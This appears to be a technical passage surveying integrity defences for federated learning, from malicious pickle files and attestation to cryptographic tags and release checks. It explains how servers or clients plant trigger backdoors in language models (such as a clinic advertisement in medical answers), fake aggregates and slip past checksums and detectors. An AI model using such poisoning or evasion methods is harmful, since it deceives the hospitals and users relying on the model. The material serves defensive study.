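Some model files can harm a computer before anyone uses the model. The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, which the PyTorch framework has long used for models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. One type of instruction can call almost any function on the machine with arguments from the file. An attacker can use it to run operating-system commands while the file is loading. Recent versions of PyTorch load only weights and other plain data by default, but users can switch this protection off.

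*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compares 15 model file formats. Pickle and four related formats allow arbitrary code execution. Four formats from the TensorFlow and Keras frameworks carry some risk, for example because a Keras model can include a layer defined by custom Python code. The researchers knew of no way to inject code through the other six, including safetensors, which stores only numerical data.

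Scanners list the functions that a file would call and look for dangerous ones, such as those that run system commands, execute text as code, open network connections, delete files or read system settings. Zhao and colleagues point out that matching names can flag a harmless model that calls a listed function for a good reason. It can also miss an attack, because an attacker can assemble a function's name from fragments so that it never appears in the file.

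Their own scanner, MalHug, also traces how data move through the extracted code, for instance from a browser's stored passwords to a network connection. The financial technology company Ant Group ran it for more than three months in 2024 on a copy of Hugging Face. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, as well as nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Some of the models stole browser passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

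That is roughly one model in 7,700, and at such a low rate false alarms are a serious problem. A scanner that caught all 91 malicious models but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 7,100 alarms, nearly 99% of them false.

The parties to a federated system can avoid this problem because they have already agreed on the model's architecture. A release only needs to deliver numbers, and clients can refuse any file that isn't in a weights-only format. Public repositories have been slower to change. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that only 6.6% of the models released with weights used safetensors. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reported that Hugging Face had offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation. A safe format only keeps out code, so a safetensors file with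 a backdoor in its weights will still load normally and pass malware scans.

### Tying the software to one reviewed version

A client can store its model safely and still run altered software around it. FL-Net, published in September 2026, addresses this by building each program that hospitals run, called a Tool, from a specific commit. A commit is a recorded state of the source code, identified by a digest, so changing a single line produces a new commit.

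FL-Net extends the build process introduced in *Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed* (2026). The system copies the source code into a clean environment and packages the program with everything it needs to run. It then tests whether the program works, looks for components with known vulnerabilities and scans the files for malware. It publishes the package only if all mandatory checks succeed. FL-Net adds tests that simulate several clients, and it links the scan results, the package and the test data to the commit.

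Human auditors then read this exact version of the code along with the test results. Each auditor who approves it adds a star, up to five, and hospitals can see the stars before they agree to run the Tool. An approval applies to one version only, so a developer can't win approval for harmless code and later replace it unnoticed. FL-Net's developers also use static analysis, which examines code without running it, but Süwer and colleagues mention this only for the platform, not for individual Tools.

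*FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to code that AI agents write for federated studies. It accepts a program only if its digest matches that of the version that passed the checks. Xu and colleagues note that this controls who can approve code but does not show that the code does the right thing.

Suppose a developer adds a line to an aggregation program, and the line increases the average by 0.05 in round 200. The line is neither malware nor a known vulnerability, and a functional test that runs for ten rounds will end before the line takes effect. An auditor who reads the code carefully may notice the line, but may miss it if the developer disguises it as a rounding correction.

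The process also makes the central build system a valuable target for attackers, because hospitals trust whatever it publishes. A commit specifies the program's code but not the trained weights, which depend on the hospitals' private data. FL-Net records which Tools, settings and sites produced a model, so an investigator can trace its origin. Proving that the aggregator ran the reviewed program requires attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running. FL-Net's evaluation simulated all the hospitals on one server, and ten real hospitals in nine countries are now beginning to use the platform.

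### Changes in memory after loading

Checking the file again can't reveal changes that malicious software or the Rowhammer technique makes in memory. To detect them, the device has to periodically recompute a checksum of the loaded weights and compare it with one computed when the weights were trusted, such as immediately after the load-time check.

Flipping a single bit can have a huge effect or almost none. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.60 into about 2 × 10³⁸, which will usually ruin the model's answers. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by about 0.00000006. A program that only looks for implausibly large weights will catch the first change but miss the second. It will also miss any moderate change that an attacker has chosen for a one-bit backdoor. A cryptographic digest catches all of these changes because it depends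 on every bit.

Simpler checksums are faster and work well against accidental faults, but an attacker can get around some of them. Suppose a device stores weights as whole numbers and uses their sum as the checksum. Flipping one bit in each of two weights can change them from 40 and 28 to 56 and 12, and both pairs add up to 68. An attacker who can flip only one bit can't keep the sum unchanged, so even this simple checksum would detect a one-bit backdoor.

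Many servers also have error-correcting memory, which typically repairs one flipped bit in a group of 64 and reports two, but can miss three or more. It offers no protection against malicious software that overwrites weights, because data that a program writes in the normal way is stored as valid.

The time needed to check a model's weights depends mainly on how fast the device can read its memory. Spoczynski and Melara give typical rates of 100 GB per second for ordinary processors and 1,000 GB per second or more for GPUs. At those rates, reading 14 GB of weights once takes at least 0.14 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.014 seconds on a GPU, and computing a digest takes longer. A device can spread the work by checking one layer at a time. With 100 layers and one check per second, it covers the whole model every 100 seconds. An attacker who alters a layer just after its check and restores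 it before the next one has well over a minute to use the altered model without the checksums revealing the change.

The device must also protect the reference value and the checking program. A Rowhammer attacker who can flip a few bits in the weights can rarely change both of these as well, but malicious software with full control of the machine can report that every check has passed.

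## Proving that the agreed aggregation was run

A server can compute a false average, sign it and log its digest, and every check on the file will still pass. Detecting this requires evidence of how the server computed the average. Special hardware can certify which program the server ran and on which inputs, or clients can attach tags to their updates so that others can test the total.

### What attestation proves

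Many server processors can run a program in a protected environment, where other software on the machine, including the operating system, can neither read nor change the program's memory. The hardware can also issue an attestation, which Rizzini and colleagues describe in two steps:

$$m = H(\text{code} \,\|\, \text{config} \,\|\, \text{init}), \qquad q = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, d)$$

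The hardware computes the measurement $m$, a digest of the program, its settings and its initial state, then signs it with a secret key $sk$. The signature also covers optional data $d$ and a nonce, a fresh number chosen by the verifier so that the machine can't pass off an old attestation as new. The verifier checks the signature $q$, which can be traced to the hardware's manufacturer, and compares $m$ with the expected value. To work out that value independently, someone has to build the program from its reviewed source code and get exactly the same bytes.

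If an operator secretly adds the line from the earlier example, which increases the average by 0.05 in round 200, the measurement changes and the verifier rejects the attestation. But if the line was already in the reviewed source code, the measurement matches the expected value and the verifier accepts the attestation.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) describes two other weaknesses of ordinary attestation. It captures the program as it starts, so it doesn't connect the program to the particular model that comes out at the end. It also often depends on secrets in protected memory, which attackers have repeatedly extracted through side channels such as timing. For example, a hospital might prove that it runs the agreed training program and then open an encrypted connection to the server. If its administrator extracts the connection's key, they can send any update, and it will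 appear to come from the attested program.

### An audit trail for every task

ExclaveFL (listed by Rizzini and colleagues under an earlier title, VerifiableFL) addresses both problems. It runs each task in an exclave, a protected environment that prevents tampering but doesn't have to keep anything secret. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security chip where software can't read it.

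After each task, the exclave produces a signed record that contains a measurement of the task's code and digests of its inputs and outputs. The table shows the records for the example round, with the values written out for readability. The table leaves out an optional task in which clients add noise to their updates for privacy.

| Task | Run by | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Client A | Model 0.50, A's data | +0.10 |
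| Training | Client B | Model 0.50, B's data | −0.10 |
| Training | Client C | Model 0.50, C's data | +0.20 |
| Aggregation | Server | +0.10, −0.10, +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Model update | Server | Model 0.50, change +0.10 | Model 0.60 |

The auditor can be a client, a regulator or someone who wants to use the model. The auditor discards any record with an invalid signature and links two records wherever an output of one has the same digest as an input of the other. The linked records form a graph that leads from the finished model back to the clients' data. The auditor then compares each measurement in the graph with a list of approved programs and checks that the graph has the expected shape.

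If the server runs every task correctly but announces 0.65, the auditor finds no record with that output. If it adds 0.05 inside the aggregation program, the program's measurement is not on the list. If it drops client B, the aggregation record has only two training outputs as inputs, and B's is missing. If it sends B a different model, B's training record in the next round has an input that no earlier task produced.

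The service that stores the records doesn't need to be trustworthy, because altered records have invalid signatures and missing ones leave gaps. A dishonest participant can still withhold records and make the audit impossible. Guo and colleagues promise that deviations will be detected, but not that evidence will always be available. Clients therefore need a rule for releases that arrive without evidence, and the safest is to reject them.

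A record proves that a task ran at least once with the stated result, but not that it ran only once. If the server adds random noise, it could therefore repeat the task until it gets a result it likes and submit only that record. The parties can prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance.

Guo and colleagues assume that any group of participants may collude, control their machines' operating systems and read everything in protected memory. Auditors must still trust the chip manufacturer, and the design doesn't cover advanced physical attacks, such as extracting a key from the security chip. The design also needs small changes to AMD's proprietary firmware, which the researchers couldn't make. Their prototype instead signs records with software in a more privileged part of the same protected machine. This software shares the main processor with programs that an attacker may control,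 so the signing key is somewhat more exposed.

The prototype trained six models, the largest of which was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. With four clients, training throughput was 5% to 11% lower than in an unprotected system. Ten rounds of GPT-2 training took 198 minutes, compared with 179 without protection. Coordinating the tasks and moving models between separate protected machines accounted for about 12 of the 19 extra minutes. Signing a record took 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data took 0.7 seconds. In a test with synthetic records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, the auditor needed 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage.

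An exclave doesn't hide the updates from the server's operator, so clients who want privacy have to add secure aggregation or noise. The records also can't show whether a hospital's data were accurate to begin with. They contain a digest of the dataset, which reveals changes made during training, but a hospital that mislabels its scans beforehand will still produce a graph that shows no fault.

### A deployed design from Google

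Google already uses attestation in a system built mainly for privacy. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how a phone can verify what a server will do with its data before uploading anything.

A program called the ledger runs in a protected environment and holds the decryption keys. A phone receives the ledger's attestation, its public key and a policy that lists every program allowed to process the upload. If the attestation is valid and the policy is acceptable, the phone encrypts and sends its data. Programs on the server must then request the decryption key from the ledger. The ledger verifies that each program is running in a protected environment and that the policy permits it, so the phone doesn't have to check them all itself.

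A policy also limits how often a program may use the data. In one example, the first program selects certain fields and the second sums them with a prescribed amount of noise, and each may read the data only once. This prevents an operator from repeating the sum to average away the noise, or drawing new noise until the result suits them. Restarting the ledger to erase its record of earlier uses doesn't get around the limit, because the decryption keys are lost too.

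Google publishes the source code of the programs that matter for privacy, with instructions for reproducing them. In the simplest version of the design, each phone has a list of approved digests and keeps a local record of what it accepted. An auditor would have to collect these records phone by phone, so a later version of the paper adds a public log to the design.

Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* reports that Google deployed the technique first in its Gboard keyboard and then in the Recorder app on Pixel phones. For Recorder, a language model inside the protected environment analyses how people use the app. Both deployments collect statistics, but the same framework can also be used for machine learning, according to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. In March 2025, InfoQ (2025) reported that Google planned to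 extend it to model training. Daly and colleagues present a prototype architecture for training language models this way. Because training takes place on the server, the model can be larger than a phone could download or run.

The privacy guarantee holds as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody on Google's side exploits its flaws. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and processor vulnerabilities from their threat model. The ledger adds little overhead to large uploads because it processes only keys, and phones can fetch its attestation from an ordinary download server.

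The design has two gaps as a check on a released model. First, phones provide no attestation because suitable hardware isn't widely available on them. An operator could therefore simulate thousands of phones whose updates all push the model in one direction. Limits on individual updates would restrict each fake phone's influence, but the protected program would still include all of their updates. Second, the operator can change the aggregate once it leaves the protected environment. Detecting such a change would require the last protected program to sign a digest of its output and clients to compare the released model with that digest.

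### Tags that add up like the updates

Cryptography can replace some of this trust in hardware. In the example round, the clients' weighted values are 60, 120 and 420, and their sum is 600. Suppose the clients share a secret multiplier, 37, which the server doesn't know. Each client $i$ also has a secret random number $r_i$ for this round and computes a tag for its value $x_i$:

$$t_i = 37\,x_i + r_i \pmod{10{,}007}$$

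The notation means that results wrap around at 10,007. With random numbers of 5,200, 1,900 and 7,400, the tags are:

- A: 37 × 60 + 5,200 = 7,420
- B: 37 × 120 + 1,900 = 6,340
- C: 37 × 420 + 7,400 = 22,940, which wraps to 2,926

The server adds the tags and gets 16,686, which wraps to 6,679. It sends this number and the total, 600, to the clients. The clients know that the random numbers add up to 14,500, so they compute 37 × 600 + 14,500 = 36,700. This also wraps to 6,679, so the total is correct.

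To pass off 650 as the total, the server would need the tag 8,529. That is 37 × 50 more than the tag it has, but the server doesn't know the multiplier, so it can only guess, with a chance of about one in 10,000. Real schemes use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless. Clients also need new random numbers in every round, because otherwise the server could return an old total with its tag.

In this toy version, anyone who can check a total can also forge one. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) separates the two abilities. Each client creates tags with its own secret key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone with the verification keys can check a total but can't create a valid tag for a different one. The tags are "homomorphic" because adding them corresponds to adding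 the updates, and "context-hiding" because they reveal nothing about individual updates. Ordinary secure aggregation masks the updates themselves.

One tag can cover many weights. In the toy version, a client would give each weight its own secret multiplier and add up the products. Bottoni and colleagues divided a model with a million parameters into ten columns and tagged each column. On a server with 32 virtual processors, a client took 2.8 seconds to create the tags and about 10 milliseconds to verify the total. The aggregator combined the tags of 1,000 clients in 15 milliseconds. These times don't include masking. Each tag was 0.28 KB, so a client's ten tags added 2.8 KB to an update that would be about 4 MB unmasked. The tags stayed the same size for a model with ten million parameters.

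The scheme works with whole numbers, so clients must round their updates. With four decimal places, accuracy on the three image datasets was the same as without the protocol. With two, accuracy on CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs, fell from 79% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among its ten classes.

Clients must trust whoever generates the system's public parameters at the start, although that party can then go offline. They also need a reliable place to publish verification keys, or the server could invent clients. A single dishonest client is enough to defeat the purpose of the check. If C colludes with the server and submits 470 instead of 420, the total becomes 650 and the release becomes 0.65, but the tag is still valid because C signed 470.

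Bottoni and colleagues have clients divide the total by the number of participants. The weighted average in the example requires clients to tag their example counts too. Otherwise, the server could report 923 examples instead of 1,000 and turn the correct total of 600 into an average of 0.65 instead of 0.6.

The verifier must also know whose updates the total should include. If the rules require all three clients, the server can't drop B without failing the check. If the rules allow dropouts, the server can falsely report that B's connection failed, and the total for A and C will pass. B will know that its update is missing, but A and C can't tell whether the connection really failed.

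### Servers that check one another

Tags of this kind can verify a sum, but many systems don't simply add up the updates. To limit the influence of poisoned updates, they may use a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. The server then has to compare updates as well as add them. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) makes such rules verifiable by using two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest.

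Each client splits its update into as many parts as there are servers, encrypts them and sends one part to each server. Decryption requires all the servers to cooperate. The client also publishes a commitment $g^u$ to each number $u$ in its update. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group in which computing $g^u$ from $u$ is easy but recovering $u$ from $g^u$ is, in general, infeasible.

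Suppose the servers need to know whether C's change of 20 hundredths is larger than A's change of 10. Before the round, they jointly generate a secret number, say 7, that no single server knows, and publish it in encrypted form. Each client uses this to multiply its values by 7 under encryption before uploading them. The servers then subtract A's encrypted value from C's and decrypt only the difference, 70. This shows that C's value is larger, but not by how much. The servers have arranged for $g$ to equal $g_0^7$, where $g_0$ is a public starting value, so another server can use the commitments to check the result:

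$$\frac{g^{20}}{g^{10}} = g^{10} = g_0^{70}$$

If the first server had reported another value for the difference, the two sides would not match. The honest server would then withhold its share of the result and the round would stop. The clients don't check anything, so it makes sense for independent institutions to run the servers.

Kasyap and colleagues tested models with 62,000 to 818,000 parameters and up to 200 clients. With 500,000 parameters, two servers and a simple rule that only limits the size of updates, each client needed 0.73 seconds and sent 20 MB, about ten times the size of a plain update. Each server needed 3.5 seconds for 200 clients. More complex rules require far more traffic. With 200 clients and a model of only 100,000 parameters, the trimmed mean required 5.9 GB, and Krum, which selects the update closest to the others, required 26 GB.

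Checking may also take more computation than Kasyap and colleagues estimate. They count one or two exponentiations per weight (plus a slower operation for Krum), regardless of the number of clients. But their procedure for Krum tests every weight for every pair of clients, and 200 clients form 19,900 pairs.

The commitments may also reveal clients' updates. If updates lie between −1 and 1 and clients round them to four decimal places, there are only 20,001 possible values, and anyone can compute $g^u$ for all of them and look for a match. Including a random number in each commitment would prevent this, but the servers' checks would have to account for that number.

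PRoVeFL can prove that the servers applied the agreed filter, provided they don't all collude. It doesn't prove that the filter removed every harmful update.

### Repeating a sample of the clients' training

Averaging fabricated updates correctly still produces a bad model, so some systems also check how clients produced their updates. In *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each client commits to its data and its result before training steps are randomly chosen for checking. A committee then repeats the chosen steps using secure multi-party computation, in which several machines work on fragments of the data that reveal nothing individually.

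This computation rounds numbers differently from a client's graphics processor, so even an honest client's result won't match exactly. Su and colleagues therefore run 100 honest steps both ways before training begins and measure the differences. To set the tolerance, they multiply the largest differences by a safety factor, which is three or four for two of their models. The committee checks both the largest difference and the whole distribution of differences, so an attacker can't hide a big change in a few weights.

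The method rejected every attack in the experiments, including some designed by an attacker who knew the tolerance, and it rejected no honest steps. With only 20 calibration steps, however, the committee wrongly rejected 32% of honest steps when the input texts were longer than those used for calibration. The models ranged from a small image classifier to Qwen3, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, but for the language models the clients trained only small add-ons to the last two layers.

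For five clients, 1,000 rounds and a model with 62,000 parameters, Su and colleagues estimate that repeating every step would take 1,920 seconds and checking a 1% sample would take 19 seconds, not counting communication. With the 1% sample, a client that skips its training in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of being caught, but one that fabricates a single update has only a 1% chance. The clients therefore pay a deposit, which they lose if they fail an audit. This may deter someone who wants to save computing time, but an attacker who needs only one false update in the last round may accept the risk.

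The committee must follow the protocol, and the method doesn't detect poisoned data. It also stops before aggregation, so the server has to prove separately that it combined the accepted updates correctly.

### Which claims can be proved today

Rizzini and colleagues divide the integrity of federated learning into seven claims. The 13 systems they reviewed use either protected hardware or zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The table shows how many systems address each claim and Rizzini and colleagues' estimate of how easy it is to implement, on a scale where 5 is easiest.

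| Claim | Systems (of 13) | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| The client used the dataset it registered | 2 | 4 |
| The client trained as agreed | 6 | 1 |
| The update is within the agreed limits | 5 | 3 |
| The client's evidence belongs to this round | 1 | 5 |
| The server admitted the right updates | 2 | 4.5 |
| The server combined them correctly | 10 | 2 |
| The server gave everyone the same result | 3 | 5 |

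The most popular claim is not easy to implement, while several easy ones receive little attention. For example, a shared log is enough to show that everyone got the same result. The claims are also largely independent. A client can invent numbers within the agreed limits without doing any training, and a server can incorrectly combine properly trained updates.

Proofs of correct aggregation are the best developed because addition takes little computation to prove. In zkFL, one of the 13 systems reviewed, the server publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it added up the submitted updates, and each client can check that its own encrypted update was included. Proving training this way takes much more computation. Su and colleagues estimate that a recent zero-knowledge method would need about 12,200 seconds for a workload that their own method checks in 19 seconds, although the figures come from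 different hardware. Rizzini and colleagues found that systems for proving training either use very small models, leave part of the computation outside the proof, or verify something simpler, such as the model's accuracy. They rate ExclaveFL as the only one of the 13 that fully covers data, training and aggregation, but note that no available hardware fully implements its design.

They excluded schemes built on specialised cryptography, such as VerifyNet, because outsiders often can't verify the results without secret parameters and because the schemes don't establish which updates the server should have admitted. Bottoni and colleagues' public verification keys solve only the first problem.

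All seven claims concern training and aggregation, so a server can prove that 0.60 is correct and then distribute 0.65. Clients can detect this by comparing the released model with the proven result. In the scheme of Bottoni and colleagues, a hospital that verifies the total can calculate the new model itself and compute its digest, so it knows exactly which file to expect without trusting the server's copy. This also works for the final round, as long as the server sends the hospital the last total and its tag, and everyone rounds and stores the weights in the same way.

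This digest won't match a compressed release, but the parties in ExclaveFL could run the compression as another recorded task, which would extend the graph to the compressed file. If users query the model through a service instead of downloading it, they would also need an attestation that the service has loaded this file and runs the agreed software around it.

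## Comparing a new model with earlier rounds

A hospital that has saved the global model from every round can check a new release without special hardware or a proof from the server. It measures how much the weights, or the model's performance on the hospital's own patients, have changed since the last round, and compares that change with those in earlier rounds. Users who can only query the model can't measure its weights, so they have to rely on fingerprint queries, which are inputs whose answers are likely to change if someone alters the model.

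### The size of the change

The simplest parameter check combines the changes in all the weights into one number, the update norm:

$$d_t = \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(w_{t,j} - w_{t-1,j}\right)^2}$$

Here $w_{t,j}$ is weight number $j$ after round $t$. The client computes the norm for a number of past rounds and takes their mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely they vary. It flags the new release if

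$$d_{\text{new}} > \bar d + k\,s$$

A larger $k$ gives fewer false alarms but more missed changes. If the past changes in the running example, which lay between 0.02 and 0.12, have a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.03, then $k = 2$ puts the threshold at 0.13. This threshold catches the false release of 0.65 but would miss one of 0.61.

The norm also ignores direction, so a release of 0.40 would look as normal as one of 0.60. In a model with many weights, a small alteration can barely increase the norm, because the sizes of changes in unrelated directions are squared before they are added. If training moves the model by 1.0 and an alteration adds 0.3 in an unrelated direction, the norm is √(1 + 0.09), or about 1.04. Few clients would notice an increase of 4%. Computing a separate norm for each layer helps if the alteration affects only a few layers.

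The client can use the largest change it has seen as its threshold, instead of one based on the mean and standard deviation. If honest rounds are interchangeable, the newest of 21 has a 1 in 21 chance of being the largest. A client that flags anything above the maximum of 20 past rounds will flag about 5% of honest releases, and with 200 past rounds it will flag about 0.5%. In practice, changes often shrink as training settles, so a maximum from the early rounds is too high for a late release, and the client does better to compare that release with recent rounds only.

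### A server that altered the last release

Zhu and colleagues tested such a check in June 2026 against the attack mentioned earlier, in which a server retrains the final model just before release. The models answered medical, mental-health and legal questions. The altered models recommended a particular clinic or service when a question contained the trigger.

Ordinary answers stayed as good as before, so a hospital that measured the model's quality on its own ordinary questions would have had no reason for suspicion. In one medical test with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the honest and altered versions both scored 7.57 out of 10 from an automatic grader, while the hidden behaviour appeared in 98% of triggered cases. That rate was 100% in many other tests, but 75% to 78% for a second model, Qwen3-8B, on mental-health and legal questions when the clients trained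 all its weights.

The weights did show the change. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 pairs of consecutive models from the honest rounds, measured the norm over the first five and last five layers, and compared the average with the final change:

| Questions | Average honest change | Change in the altered release | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.144 | 0.419 | 2.9 |
| Mental health | 0.152 | 0.386 | 2.4 |

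(The norms in the second row actually give a ratio of about 2.5.) Zhu and colleagues call this a coarse signal because the check catches only unusually large changes. The altered releases stood out because the server had added a phase of training to the normal round, and an alteration of ordinary size would pass. The experiment also doesn't establish the false alarm rate, because it compares two altered releases with an average without reporting how much the honest changes varied. If the changes in some honest rounds were also 2.4 times the average, a threshold low enough to catch both attacks would flag those rounds too.

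Zhu and colleagues also had a client continue training the altered medical model on its own data before using it. Each training step used five question-and-answer pairs:

| Steps of local training | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered cases in which the backdoor worked | 95% | 87% | 85% | 80% | 42% | 15% | 8% |

A hospital with 500 suitable examples could thus remove most of this backdoor without knowing it existed. It would still not know whether anyone had altered the release, and 8% of triggered answers would still contain the advertisement. Other backdoors may last longer. The trigger here was an everyday request, so training on ordinary questions affected the model's response to it. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with triggers made of rare words, which seldom appear in ordinary data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker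 can also make a network immune to further training.

### Servers that alter the model to extract data

A dishonest server may also alter a model during training so that a client's next update reveals the client's private examples. The client has to detect the change before it uploads anything. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) mentions as a drawback of such attacks that they risk being detected, since clients may inspect the models they receive.

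Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined four attacks of this kind, some of which their inventors had described as hard to detect. Each client keeps the model that it trained itself in the last round it joined. When a new global model arrives, the client runs three groups of tests:

- **Weights.** The client looks for patterns that ordinary training almost never produces, such as neurons in one layer that all compute nearly the same thing. These tests need no earlier model, and one positive result is enough for an alarm.
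- **Loss.** The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. With the standard settings, the client checks whether the highest loss is above 10 and has grown more than tenfold, whether the 95th percentile has more than tripled, whether over 10% of examples now have losses far above the old average, and whether the losses vary much more relative to their mean. Two positive results raise an alarm.
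- **Gradients.** An example's gradient is the direction and strength with which it would push the weights during training. The client checks whether the average strength has fallen by more than half, whether it has fallen below a tenth of its old value, and whether its variation has dropped by more than a fifth. Again, two positive results raise an alarm.

Carletti and colleagues experimented on image classifiers with 10 or 100 clients whose data differed. They ran each of 22 configurations ten times, and the server attacked in four rounds of each run, spread across training. The tests detected every attack. The false alarm rate was below 1% in 19 configurations. In the other three, all with ten clients, it was 7%, 24% and 34%. With stricter thresholds, the two highest rates fell to about 4%, and the tests still detected nearly all attacks.

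In a run of 200 rounds with four attacks, a false alarm rate of 34% would give a client about 66 false alarms, so only one alarm in 18 would be real. If the client skipped every flagged round, it would miss a third of the training. At a rate of 4%, it would get about eight false alarms, and one alarm in three would be real.

Clients don't need to take part in every round. With 30% of clients selected each round, Carletti and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.989 to 0.999. This measures how well a test separates attacked rounds from honest ones over many thresholds, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. They tested partial participation on only two of the four attacks and one dataset. A client selected for the first time compared the model with a randomly initialised one.

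On a data-centre GPU, the weight tests took 0.2 to 2 seconds, the loss tests 1 to 14 seconds and the gradient tests 11 to 19 seconds. The gradient tests would probably be too slow for many phones.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, propose a faster check that needs no earlier model. The client trains the new model for five steps on 128 of its own examples and records statistics of the most vulnerable layers after each step, including the mean, the standard deviation and the largest absolute value. It then compares the latest value $x$ of each statistic with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the earlier steps:

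$$Z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A large $Z$ means the model is changing abruptly, as it might when honest training starts to undo a manipulation. The check took less than a second on a desktop GPU.

There is much less evidence for this check. Wang and Li give detailed results for only one attack, in which $Z$ reached almost 10¹¹ for the biases (constants added to each neuron's input) of two layers. They report neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Their honest baseline came from ordinary central training, so it doesn't cover clients with different data. Even in that baseline, the largest $Z$ in a round was close to 4,000. Such values are possible because the baseline has only a few steps. For example, if a statistic goes from 0.5000 to 0.5001, 0.4999, 0.5000 and then 0.5100, its $Z$ is above 100. A threshold above 4,000 would still catch the attack they describe, but might miss a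 subtler one.

Wang and Li also argue that these attacks can't be both highly effective and stealthy in realistic systems. If the server adds a layer, the client's software will reject or ignore it because the client already knows the architecture. SEER, the stealthiest attack they discuss, relies on batch normalisation, which links the examples processed together and which many newer models no longer use. SEER also works poorly if clients train for many steps before uploading, because this overwrites the manipulation. These are good reasons to doubt the known attacks, but they don't rule out new ones.

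Loss tests with high detection rates for data extraction could easily miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model does its normal job well, as the medical example showed. A model built to extract data usually does that job badly. In one of Carletti and colleagues' examples, accuracy on a client's 64 images collapsed as soon as the manipulated model arrived.

### Clients that vote on each model

A backdoor may cause small side effects on ordinary inputs, and many clients with different data are more likely to notice them than a single client. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) built an early detection scheme on this idea. In every round, ten randomly chosen clients test the new global model on their private data and vote on whether to accept it. They judge only the combined model, so the scheme works with secure aggregation.

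Each client compares error rates class by class, since overall accuracy can hide a shift. Suppose a hospital has 200 scans, 50 from each of four classes. The old model misclassifies five scans in each class. The new one misclassifies two in each of the first three classes and 14 in the fourth. Both make 20 errors, so accuracy is 90% in both cases, but errors in the fourth class have nearly tripled. For each class $y$, the client calculates

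$$v_y = \mathrm{err}_y(w_{t-1}) - \mathrm{err}_y(w_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_y$ is the share of all its examples that belong to class $y$ and that the model gets wrong. For the fourth class, this is 5/200 − 14/200 = −0.045. The client does the same for examples that the model wrongly assigns to class $y$. With ten classes, this gives a list of 20 numbers for each round. The client votes to reject the model if the newest list lies unusually far from its nearest neighbours among the earlier lists, given how close those neighbours are to lists of their own. If at least five of the ten clients vote to reject, the server discards the model and returns to the previous one.

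Andreina and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 photographs with 100 clients and on handwritten characters with 3,550. A malicious client submitted a poisoned update in three rounds of each run, for instance to make the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. With a history of 20 rounds, the voting clients caught every poisoned model. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest models for the photographs and none for the characters. When only the server tested the photograph models, using its own small dataset, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of the honest ones.

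The length of the history made a large difference. With ten rounds, the clients missed every attack on the character model. With thirty rounds, they missed 20% to 60% of attacks on the photograph model, depending on how the data were divided between clients and server. Anyone adopting the scheme would therefore have to tune it with simulated attacks on their own task.

*CrowdGuard* (2022) later tested BaFFLe against a stronger attack by malicious clients. BaFFLe had 30 attack-free rounds to build up a history but failed to stop the attack, and the backdoor worked in 80% of triggered cases. *CrowdGuard* attributes this to BaFFLe's focus on the model's final output, which attackers try hardest to keep normal. The number of attackers may also have contributed. In *CrowdGuard*'s standard experiments, 45% of clients are malicious, whereas BaFFLe tolerates at most three malicious voters in ten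 if half of the honest ones misjudge the model.

BaFFLe assumes an honest server. The server chooses the voters, sends them the earlier models and counts the votes, so a dishonest server could use any of these steps to rig the result. Clients could reduce this risk by keeping their own copies of earlier models and publishing signed votes. To save time, Andreina and colleagues have the clients selected for each round vote on the previous round's model before they start training. The last model has no following round, so it needs a separate vote, and clients must then confirm that the released file has the same digest as the model they approved.

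Sending the history also uses a lot of bandwidth. For a 10 MB model, each voter downloads about 200 MB, or 20 MB with compression. For a 14 GB language model, 20 earlier versions would take up 280 GB, which a hospital could store but a phone couldn't.

### When honest rounds differ

Except for the weight tests and Wang and Li's check, all these checks rely on honest rounds being similar, but uneven client data can make them differ. In the running example, the full average moves the weight by 0.10. If client B's connection fails and the rules allow the server to proceed, the average of A and C is about 0.69, a change of 0.19. This is above the threshold of 0.13, so an honest release raises an alarm. A server that falsely announces 0.61 in a full round goes undetected because the change is only 0.11.

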